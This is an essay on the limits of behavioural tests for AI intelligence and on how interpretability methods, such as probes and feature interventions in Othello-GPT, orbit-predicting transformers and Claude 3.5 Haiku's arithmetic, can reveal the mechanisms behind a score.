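Experts who had to verify a claim of AGI could argue about tests for a long time, so they might prefer to open the system up and see how it works. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, makes a general case for doing so. He thinks there are hard limits to what anyone can learn about intelligence from behaviour, and that researchers should stop chasing high scores and start uncovering the mechanisms behind them. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

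1. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.
2. Some of these mechanisms involve the ability that a test is meant to measure, and others don't.
3. So good behaviour on a test can't show that a system has the ability.
4. So researchers should study the mechanism.

Suppose two taxi drivers both take the quickest route from the station to the hospital. One has memorised a list of turns, and the other knows the layout of the town. Nobody could tell them apart from that journey, so the first premise is right. But if the council closes a road on the route, the driver with the list will get lost. The third step is therefore true of a single test but not of behaviour in general. Ned Block described a machine that no behavioural test could show to be unintelligent, and concluded that intelligence depends on internal processing, but nobody could build his machine. We can find out how real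 systems work by looking inside them or by testing them further.

### Reading and altering internal states

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them many times before it produces a word. Researchers can record all these numbers, and they often train a small program called a probe to predict some fact from the numbers alone. If a probe can predict whether a sentence is about the past, the numbers contain that information.

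A model may not use the information that researchers find inside it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can work out what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object.

So researchers also alter the numbers and see whether the output changes. If someone deletes the birthdays and the prices stay the same, the prices probably don't depend on them.

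### Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations*, from 2022, describes an early experiment with a small language model called Othello-GPT. Its training data contained only lists of moves, not the rules or any picture of a board, and it learned to continue the lists with legal moves.

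It might have done this by picking up superficial patterns in the lists, or by keeping track of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that a probe could read the contents of the board from the model's internal states with high accuracy. When the researchers altered those states to match a different board, the model's moves changed to suit it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares looking inside a model to playing Othello while an unseen listener calls out legal moves, then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the game. A sceptical player could swap a few seeds and see whether the next call changed. Researchers tested the model in the same way, by changing some of its internal numbers and checking whether its next move changed.

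The simplest probes, which only add up the numbers with different weights, had given poor results. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. The first team had trained its probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, but the model represented whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. The same black disc was therefore "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. Simple probes worked once researchers trained them to make that distinction. So when a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that nobody has looked for.

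*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models. It reports up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal states to the board, and that the models represented the board in similar ways.

These results count against a strong version of Bender and Koller's claim that form carries no information about anything else. But a list of Othello moves, together with the rules, determines the state of the board, whereas text about coconuts leaves out a lot about them.

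### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers applied similar methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that people were using, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). A companion paper (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one has several unrelated functions, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million "features" in place of the neurons. Many features are active for something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 6.

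The model used two sets of features at once to add 36 and 59. One set estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other calculated that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process.

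Anyone who inferred the mechanism from the correct answer, or from the model's sensible explanation, would have got it wrong. Rapaport asked how Fortnow could know that ChatGPT had correctly explained its choice of pronoun, and this study shows how a researcher might check. The study doesn't show that the model can't add, since people who do sums in their heads also estimate and rely on memorised single-digit sums, and may misdescribe what they did.

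The study also gives some reason to think the model hadn't just memorised this sum. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which in effect meant adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. A score on a test of sums wouldn't have shown that the model used the same feature to work out the year of a journal volume.

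Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to publish successes. Their result is therefore good evidence that one model sometimes adds in this way, but it doesn't show how often.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets very accurately because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

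$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, wanted to know whether a model that could predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's law.

Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on examples of the force on a planet, expecting that a model that already relied on Newton's law would need only a few. The transformer's predictions of force were poor.

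Next, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas in the model's predictions of force, and none was Newton's. In one of them, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. The program found the right law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

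The comparison model had an easier job. A planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could learn little about that mass from positions. This may explain some of the errors, but it doesn't explain a formula that ignores distance, because the positions are enough to calculate distance.

Vafa and colleagues did all this without reading the model's internal states. They studied how it behaved when learning a new task, partly because a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Their experiment supports Millière's distrust of high scores, but it also shows that a behavioural test can reveal what an easier one missed.

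They also tested models trained on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to two lists of moves that led to the same board. A transformer that had learned to make legal moves scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.708. When the researchers trained another kind of network to reconstruct the board, its version often had some squares wrong but the same legal moves as the real board. They concluded that models often recover only "enough of" the board to find those moves. This is compatible with the findings about Othello-GPT, because a model can use a representation of the board to choose moves without using it to learn something else.

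### Which model is the better physicist?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues entered the positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

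Liu and colleagues trained new models on exact coordinates and varied how many of the planet's recent positions each model could see. They then used probes to look for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

| Positions the model could see | Fit of a probe for force ($R^2$) | Fit of a probe for the ellipse ($R^2$) | Errors in predicting orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | larger |
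| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | smaller |

The model that could use only two positions represented the force almost perfectly, as in Newton's account of orbits. The model that could use 100 represented the ellipse, as in Kepler's account, and predicted orbits better because a curve drawn through many points is less sensitive to small errors. A benchmark of orbit prediction would therefore have ranked the Newtonian model lower.

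The two teams agree that accurate predictions don't reveal the mechanism behind them, and disagree mainly about whether a general-purpose transformer can learn the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues' evidence that their transformer learned it comes from probes, which show that the force is present in the model's internal states but not that the model uses it. The probes also required knowing what to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because a researcher who had never heard of Newton wouldn't have trained one to find gravitational force.

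### Looking for characteristic errors

Researchers who study animals have never been able to record everything in a brain and rerun it with one number changed, so they have had to learn more from behaviour. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues recommend doing this through signature testing, which looks for the errors, biases and other patterns that a particular way of processing information would produce. Success testing, by contrast, checks only whether an animal or machine can solve a problem. Taylor (2015) complained in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* that a century of success testing had led to much debate but little progress.

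An experiment with bumblebees, which Gilestro describes for another purpose, shows why patterns of behaviour can be more informative than success. Bees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugary reward. Left alone with several balls, they rolled the closest one, although the demonstrator had moved one further away. A bee copying exactly would have chosen the further ball and still earned the sugar, so success alone couldn't have ruled out exact copying. The result doesn't show how much the bees understood, since a bee that had learned only to push any ball to the target would have done the same.

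Signature testing could also help to show how a model adds. The table gives the mistakes that two methods would be likely to produce.

| Method | Likely mistakes for 36 + 59 = 95 | Likely mistakes for 52 + 41 = 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding columns and carrying | 85, from forgetting to carry the 1 | none of this kind, since there is nothing to carry |
| Combining a rough total with an exact last digit | 85 or 105, from a poor rough total | 83 or 103, for the same reason |

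An answer of 85 to the first sum would hardly help to tell the two methods apart, because either could produce it. An answer of 103 to the second would be good evidence that the model used a rough total. A tester could collect such mistakes without seeing inside the model, although the reason to look for them comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study.

Knowing a mechanism can also help a tester decide where to look for failures. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) discusses a small model that could add five-digit numbers but failed on sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carried 1 has to pass through every column. This happens in about 1 in 22,000 random sums, so a test of 1,000 would probably include none. A tester who knew that the model had trouble with long carries could write 50 such sums in a few minutes.

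Errors reveal less about how a system works when it has learned to imitate people. If a language model makes the same mistakes as a person, it may process information in a similar way, or it may have been trained on a lot of text containing those mistakes. To distinguish these explanations, the tester needs problems on which a humanlike process would produce errors that people have seldom written down.

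### What validates an internal measure

A probe is also a test, so its users need to show that it measures what they say it does. The same goes for a feature that researchers have labelled "Texas" because it is active in text about Texas. Hu and colleagues warn that some popular techniques have produced convincing pictures that had little to do with what the network was computing.

Researchers mostly check such measures against behaviour. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it says Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas active along the way, which suggested that the model first identified the state and then its capital. To check this, they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model said Sacramento. They regard effects like this on a model's output as their most important validation. (They also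 found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin operating alongside the two steps, so a single correct answer can come partly from reasoning and partly from association.)

Checking probes against behaviour isn't circular. A probe could eventually become more trusted than the evidence first used to check it, as the thermometer did, if it correctly predicted many results its designers hadn't already seen. But probes are still new, and an advocate of looking inside can't dismiss behaviour as evidence while relying on it to check every probe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly argues that behaviour should continue to guide and limit hypotheses about mechanisms.

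Altering a system can also mislead researchers. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which zebra finches sang badly as soon as researchers briefly silenced a certain brain region, but soon recovered their song when the region was permanently destroyed. The region isn't essential for singing, but silencing it had disturbed other parts of the brain that could work without it. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers remove a component. An effect on behaviour shows that the component matters under those conditions, but not what it does.

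### From one model to another

Even a well-checked finding may be true of only one model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify extending it to others. His test case was a simple component, an attention head that draws information from the immediately preceding piece of text. He looked for such heads in models of four sizes, with nine versions of each size that differed in their random starting values.

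The heads appeared at about the same stage of training in nearly all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens of text, and somewhat earlier in the larger ones. Their position in the network varied much more. So a researcher who finds one of these heads can reasonably expect similar models to develop one early in training, but can't assume it will be in the same place. Trott adds that knowing what a head attends to isn't enough to establish its function. His largest models had only 410 million parameters, so the leading models may differ.

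Mechanisms for arithmetic vary more widely. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) cites a model that learned to add numbers that wrap around at a fixed value, so that 5 + 7 gives 2 if they wrap around at 10. It turned the numbers into rotations around a circle, like the hand of a clock. This method differs from both column addition and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rough totals. A researcher who knows how one model adds can't assume that another adds the same way, even if both get every answer right.

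### Which mechanism would count as intelligence?

Even if researchers had a complete and accurate account of how a model answers questions, they would still need to know which mechanisms amount to reasoning, and there is no agreed list.

The human brain is the obvious standard, but scientists only partly understand it. Hu and colleagues recount that neuroscientists once hoped to explain object recognition by finding single cells that respond to, say, faces. They later studied patterns across many cells, and then how those patterns change over time. Even a complete account of the brain would describe only one way to be intelligent, and Block's Martians might be intelligent in a different way.

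Gilestro is wary of critics who reject a performance only because of the process behind it. He accepts that such an objection can be sound, but criticizes people who raise one whatever the process turns out to be. A critic who says that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't really add, because it uses rough totals, should be able to say which methods would count as adding and whether people always use them.

People can more easily agree on which mechanisms don't count as intelligence. If researchers found that a model had solved a programming problem by recalling the published fix, most people would stop treating that pass as evidence of programming ability, even without a theory of intelligence. Evidence about mechanisms can help with the hardest term in Bayes' rule to estimate, the chance that a system without the ability would pass. If researchers instead found that the model had worked out the fix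 from the code, they could rule out recall as the explanation and would have better grounds for expecting it to fix other bugs.

Looking inside a system narrows the possible explanations of a score, but it doesn't define what the test is meant to measure. For example, an account of a model's internal states could establish whether it carries the 1, but not whether carrying the 1 is necessary to count as adding.
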